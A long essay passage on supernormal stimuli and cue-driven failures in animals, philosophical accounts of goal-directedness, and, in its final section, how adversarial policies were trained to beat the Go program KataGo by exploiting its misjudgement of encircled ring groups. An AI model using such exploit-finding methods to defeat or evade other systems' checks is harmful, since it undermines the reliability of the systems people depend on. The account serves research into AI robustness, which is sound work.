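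Peak shift can also be useful. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, gave bumblebees rewarding artificial flowers that resembled unrewarding ones. The bees came to prefer new colours that were harder to confuse with the unrewarding flowers, even though these colours differed from that of the average rewarding flower.

In the earlier example, rewarding flowers vary around size 50 and unrewarding ones around 40. If both have a standard deviation of 10 and are equally common, a flower of size 50 is rewarding 62 per cent of the time, one of size 60 is rewarding 82 per cent of the time, and one of size 70 is rewarding 92 per cent of the time. Flowers this large are increasingly rare, but on these odds alone a bee should prefer the largest flower it can find, with no upper limit. Lynn and colleagues nevertheless describe peak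 shift as a limited preference, so an animal's response seems to depend on more than the odds, perhaps because very unusual flowers carry other risks.

### Receptors and simple networks

Spence assumed bell curves, which don't fit the results of some experiments. In one, published by Kalish and Guttman in 1957, pigeons got food for pecking at either of two colours whose wavelengths were only 10 nanometres apart. If the tendencies to peck at each colour simply added up, the birds should have pecked much more at the colour in between, but they pecked only slightly more. Bell curves also cannot produce a response that keeps growing as a sound gets louder or a light gets brighter. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, argues that the difference between intensity and features such as pitch begins in the sense organs.

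Ghirlanda and Enquist start from receptors, the cells that react to light or sound. They describe a stimulus by how active it makes each receptor, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure the "overlap" between two stimuli, they multiply the two activities for each receptor and add up the products. An animal's response to a new stimulus depends on that stimulus's overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one.

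Suppose a rewarded light produces an activity of 0.5 in a single receptor, and a dimmer, unrewarded light produces 0.3. A new light with activity *s* then scores 0.5*s* − 0.3*s*, or 0.2*s*. The rewarded light scores 0.10, but a light with activity 0.8 scores 0.16. The score keeps rising with brightness until the receptor reaches its maximum. If the dimmer light is the rewarded one, the score rises as the light gets dimmer.

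Colour differs from intensity because a change in wavelength makes some receptors more active and others less. A light whose colour is far enough from the rewarded one stimulates the wrong receptors, and the response falls. The model therefore predicts that the response peaks at a particular colour or pitch, but rises or falls steadily with intensity.

Rats behaved much as predicted in a 1975 experiment by Huff, Sherman and Cohn. Some were rewarded when a noise was at 78 decibels but not at 87, and others were rewarded at 87 but not at 78. Both groups responded more to sounds beyond the rewarded one, so rats that had learned to respond to the quieter noise responded most to even quieter ones. Herring gulls usually preferred the lighter of two grey dummy eggs, as expected if brightness works like intensity, although they did not reliably prefer white.

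The model needs a further assumption to explain why gulls prefer larger eggs. If the images of a normal egg and a larger, equally bright one fall on the same part of a gull's eye, the larger image stimulates extra receptors around the edge. But those receptors previously registered nest material whether or not an egg was there, so they don't affect the score, and the larger egg scores no higher than the normal one. One possibility is that a gull sees its eggs from many distances, so an egg has sometimes filled most of its view.

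In 1993, Enquist and Arak made a similar argument about mate choice using an artificial neural network, a set of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. According to Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented the female's response. They trained the network with a procedure that mimicked natural selection. Such networks can respond more strongly to some new patterns than to those they were trained on. If females have such hidden preferences, males with exaggerated tails could benefit even though females gained nothing by preferring them.

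Critics replied in 1995 that very simple networks may not work like the recognition systems of real animals. The networks' responses to exaggerated signals, they argued, may not closely resemble peak shift or supernormal responses, and a preference for symmetry in similar models might result from how the modellers set them up. They did not object to neural networks in general, since more elaborate ones reproduce known properties of vision. Their objection is strongest against any claim that a hidden preference is inevitable, because a network of a few units can show only that a bias is possible, not that a bird has it.

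Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge that the overlap model has gaps too. Lines tilted at different angles overlap only in a small region near their centres, yet pigeons' responses to them fall off gradually with the angle, much as they do for colour. To explain this, the model would need to include some processing after the receptors.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

The explanations differ in what an animal must have met and in how it should respond to extreme stimuli.

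| Explanation | What the animal or its ancestors met | Response to very extreme stimuli | If the unrewarded stimulus is on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided selection | Costly objects on one side of the normal range, none on the other | May rise, level off or fall | Changes only over generations |
| Peak shift with bell curves | An unrewarded stimulus close to the rewarded one | Falls | The preference reverses |
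| Receptor overlap | A rewarded and an unrewarded stimulus | Rises for intensity, falls for colour and pitch | The preference reverses |

*Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a shifted peak from an "area shift", in which the peak stays put but the response is stronger on one side of it, and from an "open-ended" preference, in which the response does not decline within the range tested. Testing only one exaggerated object, as many early experimenters did, cannot distinguish between these patterns. The paper recommends measuring responses at many points along a scale.

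A preference may look open-ended only because the range tested was too narrow. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarizes a 1971 experiment in which twelve pigeons learned to tell two light intensities apart. Six were tested with only three intensities beyond the rewarded one, and two of these responded most to the most extreme. The other six were tested over a wider range, and all of them responded most to an intensity short of the extreme. This counts against an endless preference for intensity, though another factor, such as a dislike of glare, could also have reduced responses at the extreme.

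An experimenter could also compare first-time breeders with experienced ones. If gulls learn to prefer large eggs by sitting on their own, birds that have never seen an egg should lack the preference. If those birds already have it, the preference is inherited rather than learned, but the overlap model could still hold because it treats evolution as another way of linking a stimulus to a response. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reports that responses to new stimuli follow much the same patterns whether animals learn or inherit them, and finds no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses.

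The best test of one-sided selection is a species that encounters oversized objects and suffers for accepting them. Some birds are hosts to brood parasites whose eggs are larger than the hosts' own. If Staddon's explanation is right, these birds, unlike related species without such parasites, should have an upper limit on the size of egg they accept.

The explanations are compatible. Selection may determine which errors matter, while receptors and learning determine how a response extends to things an animal has never met. A gull could then prefer giant eggs because its nervous system extrapolates and because selection has not acted against that preference.

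### Sticklebacks and exaggerated males

If preferences of this kind extend to mates, they could affect how animals evolve. William Rowland tested for such a preference in female three-spined sticklebacks, small fish whose males court by circling. He moved two dummy males of different sizes on a carousel that roughly imitated the circling and recorded which one a female followed. Females followed the larger dummy more, even when it was 25 per cent longer than the largest male in the population.

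Females divided their attention between the dummies roughly in proportion to size, and visible area was the best predictor of the split. A dummy 25 per cent longer than another of the same shape has 56 per cent more area, so it should get about 61 per cent of the attention. This preference is much weaker than in popular accounts, where an animal abandons everything else for the exaggerated version.

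If females choose among real males in the same way, a male slightly larger than any before him would have an advantage as soon as he appeared, without any change in the females. Lindsay and colleagues argue that biologists should treat such biases as the simplest explanation for exaggerated ornaments, and consider more complicated explanations only if that one fails. But following a dummy is an early stage of courtship, and Rowland's females had no chance to reject the dummy at the nest.

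### Jewel beetles on beer bottles

The biologists Gwynne and Rentz reported in 1983 that male jewel beetles in Australia were trying to mate with "stubbies", short brown beer bottles. After finding males on discarded bottles, they placed four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) quotes their report that two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males mount the bottles, and none left unless the researchers removed it. One male held on while ants bit its genitals.

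Scientific American's *IgNobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* reports that wine bottles of a different shade of brown attracted none of the beetles. Colour seems to matter, but wine bottles also differ from stubbies in shape and surface, so the comparison cannot show which feature the beetles respond to.

The reported test does not show that male beetles prefer a bottle to a female, though people often cite the beetles as a textbook example of a supernormal stimulus. The males were not offered both side by side, so the test shows only that a bottle is enough to trigger mating. Their refusal to leave suggests a preference, but a bottle may simply lack whatever cue makes a male let go at the end of a real mating. Placing a female, or a life-sized model of one, next to each bottle would show whether males prefer the bottle.

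### Begging calls of brood parasites

Common cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the young cuckoo throws out the host's eggs or chicks. It then has to get its two foster parents to bring as much food as they would for a whole brood. Davies and colleagues found in 1998 that the calls of a single cuckoo chick stimulated reed warblers about as much as a whole brood of their own. In other playback experiments, cuckoo calls made red-winged blackbirds bring more food, and the calls of another parasite, the shiny cowbird, had the same effect on house wrens and great tits.

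These calls are exaggerated for one chick, but a warbler hears several hungry chicks in every normal breeding season, so a cuckoo that sounds like a brood may be imitating a natural stimulus rather than exceeding it. Horsfield's bronze cuckoo is a clearer example of imitation. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how newly hatched chicks of this species call like fairy-wrens, their usual hosts, but gradually come to sound like young thornbills if they are moved to a thornbill's nest. This change suggests that exaggeration alone is not enough.

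In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. They played begging calls through a speaker at nests in north-eastern China for an hour at a time and counted the parents' feeding visits. The calls came from young swallows, from cuckoos in reed warbler nests or, in the last year of the study, from a cuckoo in a swallow nest. They also counted visits during an hour when the speaker was silent.

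Male swallows fed their chicks less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during swallow calls or silence, although the researchers had expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding. Females fed less often only during the calls of cuckoos from warbler nests.

The cuckoo recordings were quieter, at about 62 and 59 decibels compared with 66 for the swallows, which might partly explain why the two species' calls had different effects. The lower volume does not easily explain why the males fed less during the cuckoo calls than in silence. The silent hour always came first, so disturbance might have reduced feeding later, although the analysis allowed for the order. Because the two comparisons have different weaknesses, together they make a real reduction likely. The evidence for cuckoos from swallow nests is weaker, because all those calls came from one chick about a week older than the swallows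 in the test.

Tian and colleagues conclude that cuckoo calls are not a universal supernormal stimulus. Their results fit the view that cuckoos have adapted to the particular cues their usual hosts respond to. A louder or faster version of the swallows' own calls might still have increased feeding, so the results do not rule out an effect of exaggeration.

### What limits exaggeration when it is costly

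An animal's preference may have no limit in the range it meets, but the animals it prefers have to pay for what they display. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (2018) calculates how far males should exaggerate a signal that females prefer. The starting point is the size of signal that would suit a male best if females took no information from it. As male quality increases, the excess over that size levels off at

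λσ / β

where λ is the strength of the females' preference, σ is larger when exaggeration is cheaper, and β measures how steeply the starting size rises with male quality. If λ and β are both 1, halving σ from 2 to 1 halves the maximum excess from 2 units to 1. The females' preference is just as strong in both cases. So an animal may never meet the version it would like best because no male can afford it, which is the very situation in which one-sided selection would leave the preference unchecked.

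A preference can also harm the animal that has it. A male beetle's preference for large, glossy objects may still help him reproduce if he seldom meets a bottle, just as a goose may do well to retrieve every rounded object if nearly all of them are eggs. Where bottles are common, selection should favour males that are choosier or give up sooner, provided that males differ in these traits and pass the differences on.

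Hosts of brood parasites are in a harder position, because parents that ignored intense begging would also neglect their own chicks when they were hungriest. How much food the parents can catch also limits their response. Barn swallows normally bring more food to needier chicks, but earlier research that Tian and colleagues cite found that the parents stop doing this once the chicks need more than they can supply, so a stronger signal then cannot get a chick any more food.

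### Human food and media

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett extended the idea to people in a book on supernormal stimuli. She argued that people now encounter exaggerated versions of the things their instincts for food, sex and defending territory evolved to respond to. On this view, sweets exaggerate the sweetness of ripe fruit, much as a giant dummy egg exaggerates the size of a real one.

In experiments, people who learn to distinguish two tones or shapes can show peak shift, much as pigeons do. But they can also work out a rule such as "the larger one is correct" and apply it to any size, which produces an open-ended preference through a different process. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that peak shift appears when such rules are hard to use.

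These laboratory tasks do not show that sweets or television are supernormal stimuli. People also buy sweets because they are cheap, keep well and are on sale everywhere, and none of these reasons applies to a bird choosing a dummy egg on the rim of its nest. To test food fairly, researchers could offer people a series of drinks, from less sweet than any fruit to far sweeter than the ripest, at the same price and in random order. If people preferred a drink sweeter than any fruit, the test would show a preference for something beyond the natural range, though this would not by itself explain how much they eat.

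## Whether such failures show that an animal has no goal

A wasp that goes back underground fifteen times, an ant that walks in a circle for hours and a gull that prefers a giant dummy to an egg all seem to have lost track of what their behaviour is for. Some philosophers have concluded that the wasp never knew what its behaviour was for. Keijzer quotes Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2004 that the wasp appears to have "no conception of the overall goal of the sequence". Whether that follows depends on what kind of fault the animal shows and on what counts as a goal.

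### Three different faults

In all three cases an animal responds to a cue that usually goes with a useful end, and then something separates the two.

| | Digger wasp | Army ants | Herring gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | Prey stored in the nest | Staying with the colony and reaching prey or a new camp | A full clutch under the sitting bird |
| Cue that stands in for the end | Prey lying at the entrance | Trail pheromone | Size, colour and speckling of a rounded object |
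| What normally ties them together | Prey stays where the wasp puts it | The trail leads to the colony or the front of the raid | The egg-like objects near a nest are eggs, and none is gigantic |
| What cuts the tie | A person or a slope moves the prey | The trail closes on itself | An experimenter makes an oversized dummy |
| Whether the behaviour stops by itself | Often, though some wasps were still repeating it when the test ended | Sometimes, when a few ants stray and others follow | Each retrieval ends normally, but the preference remains |
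| Cost | Time, and the prey if the wasp gives up | Exhaustion and separation from the colony; nobody has counted the deaths | Probably small if the gull also keeps its own eggs |

The wasp has a routine that restarts, because she recreates its cue each time she puts her prey back at the entrance.

Each ant in a mill follows its rule continuously, without restarting it, and does what it would do on a good trail. The failure comes from the group, because the ants together keep renewing the signal they follow.

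The gull's fault is a preference for larger dummies that had no upper limit in the range tested, although the biggest ones caused some fear. A memory for recent failures could free the wasp, and perhaps the ant, from repeating the same behaviour. It would not help the gull, which isn't repeating anything and has got the object it preferred.

### The argument from brittleness

The inference from failure to the absence of a goal has two premises:

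1. An agent with a goal changes its behaviour once that behaviour stops working.
2. This animal does not change its behaviour once it stops working.
3. Therefore, this animal does not have the goal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. The second premise does not describe the gull, because the gull's retrieval itself works well. It does describe many digger wasps, but about a third of those in Brockmann's test changed what they were doing.

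The first premise leaves out several conditions. An agent with a goal will change its behaviour only if it registers the failure, has something else it can do, and expects the alternative to be worth the effort. People who want a lift will press the button again and again, although only the first press has any effect.

A weaker version of the argument treats the failure only as evidence that the animal has no goal. Suppose a wasp with the goal of a stocked nest has a 10 per cent chance of repeating her routine fifteen times, and a wasp with only a fixed rule has a 60 per cent chance. If the two kinds seemed equally likely beforehand, fifteen repetitions lower the probability that she has the goal from 50 per cent to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 per cent. But if a wasp with the goal has no other way of bringing in her prey, she too might have a 60 per cent chance of repeating the routine,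 and then the repetitions are no evidence either way.

The argument that such failures show an animal has no goal depends on what an agent with a goal would do, and people who study goals disagree about that.

### Goals as persistence and flexibility

One approach defines goals by behaviour alone. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews the version that the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended in the 1970s, which rests on persistence and plasticity. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, define persistence as returning to a course towards the goal after a deviation, and plasticity as finding such a course from various starting points. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so that even a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has a little of it, whereas Nagel wanted to exclude such cases.

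By this standard, the cricket test shows goal-directed behaviour. The twelve wasps that brought their prey back from all of Brockmann's positions were persistent and flexible, but they were restoring the prey to the entrance, not to the nest. The first premise of the argument from brittleness is therefore almost the opposite of this view, which holds that a goal-directed system carries on after a disturbance. At most, the test shows that the wasp's goal is more immediate than the observer assumed.

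It is hard to say which outcome is the goal. Okasha argues that behaviour alone is consistent with many different goals, and that the definition works poorly for goals an animal never reaches. For example, a salmon may head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up. The definition fits people poorly too, because they often switch goals or give up. It would also imply that the five wasps that stopped looking for their prey were less goal-directed than the twelve that went round and round, which is hard to believe without knowing why they stopped.

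Okasha concludes that goal-directed processes form a real category only if they share some feature inside the system. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. If he is right, a failure matters as evidence about what happens inside the animal.

### Goals as the best prediction

Dennett treats the animal as a rational agent, works out what it ought to do given its supposed beliefs and desires, and checks whether it does. If the predictions are good, then for Dennett the animal has those goals, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

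Under Dennett's definition, brittle behaviour counts against a goal only if it makes predictions based on that goal fail. An observer who assumed that the Peckhams' wasp wanted to store her grasshopper, and who knew that she could drag it straight in, would have expected her to do so as soon as she found it out of place. That prediction would have been wrong in about fifteen rounds out of eighteen. The same assumption predicts her behaviour much better during the rest of the season, when she hunts, comes home and fills her nest undisturbed. Its accuracy therefore depends on which situations the observer includes, and Dennett's definition has no rule for how many experiments to weigh against how many ordinary days.

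It also matters whether a simpler description would predict the same behaviour. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that a goal explains a range of behaviour only if no single mechanism accounts for the same range. He uses Dennett's example of a thermostat that "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees. The thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism accounts for everything it does, whereas an animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, can meet it.

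Whether a wasp meets Bennett's condition depends on which part of her behaviour is considered. One cue, prey lying at the entrance, explains nearly all the trips she makes underground while prey waits outside, so attributing a goal to her adds little to an explanation of this step, which the cricket test interrupts. But no single cue explains all of her hunting, digging, remembering several nests and feeding her young in order of age, so attributing a goal may well be justified for the whole cycle. An ant's trail following seems more like the thermostat's behaviour, since one rule explains both the raid and the mill.

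### Purposes that come from selection

The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan instead defines a trait's purpose by its history, as roughly what the trait did for the animal's ancestors that explains why it still exists. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that definitions which ignore history deal badly with things that cannot perform their function. For example, a heart too diseased to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, and doctors call it diseased because it fails to do so.

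The same reasoning applies when a rule fails in an experiment. The wasp's trip underground still has its purpose on the fortieth round, although by then it achieves nothing. The gull's behaviour may count as a failure only because of its evolutionary history. The bird gets the object it prefers, but that object is a dummy that will never hatch, and the bird's ancestors left descendants by recovering real eggs.

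Evolutionary history does not always determine precisely what a behaviour is for. Biologists disagree about whether the wasp goes into her burrow to turn round, to clear the tunnel or to check for intruders. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that what selection has favoured is often vague, but holds that the vagueness is local. That seems right for the wasp, because in all three explanations the behaviour helps her get prey safely into the nest.

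If purposes come from selection, the argument from brittleness fails, because nothing an animal does now could take the purpose away. But a rule or a heart can have this kind of purpose as much as an animal can, so the wasp's behaviour can have a purpose even if the wasp has no aim. In a 2004 book that Keijzer quotes, Millikan wrote that the wasp "seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity".

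### Whether rats work for food they no longer want

Psychologists who study learning use a much stricter definition. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on both a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. The standard test is to remove the desire and see whether the animal performs the action less often.

*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes an early success by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then took the lever away and paired one kind of pellet with stomach illness until the rats refused to eat it. When the experimenters returned the lever, rats that now disliked the pellet they had worked for pressed less than rats that now disliked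 the free one.

All the rats had been ill, so illness in general cannot explain the difference. The lever delivered no pellets during the final test, so the rats could not learn then that pressing it now produced something nasty. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellet.

Earlier attempts had failed, apparently because of how the rats were paid. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. The earlier experimenters had used interval schedules, in which a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. If *B* is the rate of pressing, the rate of reward *Y* is

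*Y* = *nB* on a ratio schedule, and roughly *Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*) on an interval schedule,

where *n* is the chance of a pellet per press, *t* is the average interval and *a* depends on the animal and the conditions. Suppose *n* is 0.1, *t* is one minute and *a* is 1. A rat that goes from 10 presses a minute to 20 doubles its income on the ratio schedule, from one pellet a minute to two. On the interval schedule its income rises by only about 5 per cent, so the rat gets little sign that its pressing matters.

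In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues matched the ratio and interval schedules, first for the chance of reward per press and then for the overall rate of reward. Both times, only the ratio-trained rats pressed less when the pellet lost its value. But interval training does not always produce a habit. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with either one lever or two levers that earned different foods. Only the rats trained with two levers pressed less for a food that had lost its value, and they did so even when just one lever was present in the test.

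Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the same activity can be either an action or a habit, depending on training. This is a problem for the argument that brittle behaviour shows an animal has no goal. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for a pellet it won't eat is behaving as pointlessly as the wasp, but a rat trained differently presses the same lever with a goal. The first rat's failure is evidence about what controls its pressing now, but much weaker evidence about what rats can do.

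In the cricket test, the experimenter breaks the link between the wasp's actions and their result but leaves a stored cricket as valuable as ever, so it is not a test of this kind. It is closer to another of Dickinson's criteria, which requires an animal to respond when the causal relation between action and reward changes. Okasha thinks this criterion is too strict, since an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn new causal relations. If so, a wasp could fail the cricket test and still have a goal.

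Baerends came closer to the pellet test when he removed larvae from nests and found that the wasps stopped bringing food, which is useless in a nest without a larva. But larvae also die naturally, so selection could have produced a rule to stop hunting when the nest is empty. The rats are better evidence for a goal because they don't inherit a rule about levers and sugar pellets.

### Limited agents, single steps and simple rules

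Any agent that relies on cues can be misled, and it is hard to see how an agent could do without them. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that goal-directed activity in general starts and stops in response to such cues, which they call "markers", rather than to the goal itself. Blood platelets, for example, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a wound exposes. They have no receptor for the injury itself, so the same sequence on a diseased artery wall can set off a clot where there is no wound.

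A marker can even work better than the end it stands for. A mammal eats to nourish its tissues, but the nutrients can take hours to reach them. If it stopped eating only when they arrived, it would eat far too much, so it stops partly in response to its stomach stretching. Hill and colleagues define goal-directedness without requiring that anything has a goal in mind. Their examples show that the fact that a process can be deceived is no sign that it lacks direction, though they do not show that platelets want something.

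A mistake at one step of a behaviour may also reveal very little about the other steps. In French Guiana, Pašukonis, Beck and colleagues (2017), in *Induced parental care in a poison frog*, put unrelated tadpoles on the backs of ten male and ten female frogs. All twenty carried the tadpoles to water, although females of this species normally carry tadpoles only from the exact spot where they laid their own eggs. In a comparison group that the researchers had brushed with jelly from a clutch of eggs, only one frog in twenty went to a pool.

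The frogs had taken on the wrong tadpoles, but they navigated to pools well. They travelled 36.5 metres on average to the first pool, and their paths were nearly straight, scoring 0.87 where 1 is a perfect line. Males were about as fast and accurate as on natural trips. One female reached a pool that had dried up and went on to another. On its own, the first step would make the frogs seem easily fooled, and the journey would suggest a good memory for places and some ability to recover from a setback. Neither proves that a frog represents the survival of the young as its goal.

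The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known advocate of another defence, that simple rules can beat elaborate ones when information is poor. Suppose an animal needs to know how many days a patch of flowers takes to refill, and inherits a fixed guess that is wrong by one day. A cleverer animal ignores the guess and averages its own observations, which are unbiased but have a standard deviation of four days. After *n* independent observations, the average has an expected squared error of 16/*n*, while the fixed guess always has a squared error of 1. The cleverer animal does worse on average until it has made sixteen observations, and it may die before then. Combining the guess with the observations could beat both, but only if the animal knew how far to trust each.

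An agent with a goal may have good reason to follow a rule, even though the rule will sometimes misfire. Because simple rules can also produce successful behaviour, success alone doesn't show that an animal has a goal. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which scan the ground and then take long detours to reach their prey, as if they had planned the route. Experiments found that they choose a direction by a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in view. Okasha infers that the spiders don't plan. That may go too far, because the spider loses sight of its prey on the way and something must keep it going, but the rule explains much of what had looked like foresight.

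### What the kind of failure reveals

These objections defeat the argument as a proof, but failures can still be informative. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) points out that evolution makes behaviour look rational in natural conditions whether or not the animal has beliefs and desires. An experimenter can therefore find out whether it has them only by testing it where the usual relations between events no longer hold.

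Heyes and Dickinson's best example is a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then made each peck cancel the food. The pigeon pecked and got nothing, and after a while it stopped. Food then followed the signal again, so the pigeon started pecking and lost it again. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials, and Heyes and Dickinson report that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

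The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably go on believing that its approach works if it still gets food often enough, say on 30 per cent of trials. But the pigeon resumed pecking because it had been getting food without pecking, whereas a bird with a correct belief about pecking would have continued to hold back. Its pecking depended on whether food had recently followed the signal, not on what the pecking did.

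This is much more informative than a count of errors. For the wasps, the corresponding evidence is Brockmann's final trial, in which every wasp pulled her prey in once it was back in its usual place. They responded to the prey's position, however many times they had already been down the burrow. Similarly, gulls roll in ever larger dummy eggs, which suggests that they respond to size on an open-ended scale rather than comparing each object with a remembered egg.

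Finding the variable that a behaviour depends on does not always count against the animal having a goal. Babcock and McShea recount an experiment on dung beetles, which roll their ball away from the dung pile at night before a rival can steal it. Beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to a straight line, but those with small shields blocking their view of the sky became disoriented. The experiment showed what the beetles steer by, but it gives no reason to doubt that they were trying to get away, just as getting lost in fog does not show that a walker had no destination.

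Sometimes the variable an animal follows is different from the benefit it gains. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is constant light, because an experimenter can steer them with lamps, but that the function of the movement is to maintain a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. On either account, plankton can follow a lamp without gaining the benefit.

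An animal's behaviour after a cue has misled it is better evidence about its goal than the failure itself. A driver who relies on a fuel gauge that sticks at "full" runs out of petrol once and then finds another way to check. If an animal likewise replaces several different bad cues with better ones, its behaviour is hard to explain without a goal that the cues all serve. The Peckhams' wasp abandoned her usual routine within each session but returned to it the next morning.

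An animal that clearly fails to adapt may still have a goal but lack information. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that had worked for sugar solution or food pellets while hungry. Thirst changed how hard they worked for each only if they had already consumed both while thirsty. Without that experience, they did not know what the rewards were worth to a thirsty rat. An experimenter who overlooked this would have wrongly concluded that the rats had no goal.

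### Reliable pursuit with a narrow range

An animal can therefore fail completely outside natural conditions and still achieve its goal reliably within them. Suppose one animal follows a rule that succeeds 98 per cent of the time in natural conditions and never outside them, while another works out what to do in each case and succeeds 90 per cent of the time everywhere. The first does better overall as long as unnatural conditions make up less than about 8 per cent of its life. In an experiment conducted only in unnatural conditions, the first would always fail and the second would still succeed 90 per cent of the time.

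Predicting whether a wasp will stock her nest this summer requires knowing how often prey goes missing where she lives, and it hardly matters which definition of a goal she meets. But her record in ordinary years is a poor guide to what she would do in a new situation. For example, an observer who had seen a hundred cells filled on level sand would still not know what she would do on a slope where every cricket rolls away.

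## Whether searching ahead prevents such failures: evidence from computer programs

A wasp on a steep slope would lose fewer crickets if she could foresee them rolling away. Planning therefore seems like a way to prevent such failures, but biologists can rarely test this because they can't make an animal plan more without changing something else about it. Researchers can test it with a program that plays a board game by changing only how many positions the program examines before each move.

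### How a Go program combines judgement with search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates how likely KataGo is to win from a given position and how promising each possible move is.

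KataGo then refines these estimates with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each addition counts as one "visit". Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how the search repeatedly walks down the tree. On KataGo's own turns, it follows the move with the highest value of

*V* + *απ*√(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*)

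Here *V* is KataGo's average estimated chance of winning in the positions examined after that move, and *π* is the network's rating of how promising the move is. *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of visits to the move, and *α* sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and follows the move with the lowest result. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

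The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the search has tried less often. The search can therefore reverse an initial assessment of a move. But *V* and *π* come from the same network, and the true result replaces the network's estimate only where a line of play reaches the end of the game.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, but lost all 1,000 games after the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early. They then trained a new adversary against this version.

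According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new adversary let KataGo surround a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones now formed a ring, which the adversary could capture. KataGo had many chances to save the ring, but it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

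| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The drop from 82 to 72 per cent could be chance, since there were only 50 games at each of the two highest settings. The drop from 97.3 to 72 per cent is too large to be chance, so search did help. But 4,096 visits already made KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and ten million took over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

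The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it was not a strong player in general. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its method from its games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even when he gave the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. He also beat another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move.

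KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that such programs struggle to judge groups of stones that form a closed loop, which *Adversarial policies in Go* describes as normally very rare. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled testing several other programs around 2020 or 2021 and finding that they had the same weakness.

KataGo's failure is more like that of a gull with a giant egg than like an ant mill. The ring of stones resembles a mill only in shape, since the stones do not move and KataGo is not repeating anything. KataGo evaluated the ring in a way that worked for ordinary groups, but such rings had seldom appeared in its training games, which were its natural conditions. The adversary had the experimenter's role, though it found the weak spot by trial and error. Because the adversary was built to beat KataGo, its win rate does not show how often KataGo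 would fail against ordinary opponents.

### Why more search helped only in part

KataGo's search can detect the danger only if it considers the moves that complete the encirclement. But a network that rates the ring as safe will also rate those moves as pointless, so the search spends little time on them.

Suppose the network gives an encircling move a *π* of 0.01 and estimates that KataGo would have a 99 per cent chance of winning after it. A more natural reply has a *π* of 0.6 and leaves KataGo with a 97 per cent chance. If *α* is 1, the encircling move gets about 20 visits in a search of 4,096, or about 1,600 in a search of ten million. If the network rates the next encircling move just as poorly, that move gets none of the 20 visits and about 10 of the 1,600. The third gets none in either search. Even if we ignore KataGo's replies in between, about 2,400 times as much search reaches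 only one more step of the attack.

These numbers are invented, but the adversary needed many such steps. In one game on the project's website, surrounding KataGo's group took more than 100 moves. The network makes the same mistake about nearly every position in a line of play until the line comes close to the capture, so averaging more of its estimates does not correct the error. This would explain why KataGo recognised the danger so late, and also why search helped at all, since a larger search is more likely to reach a position where the loss is plain.

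### Attempts to repair KataGo

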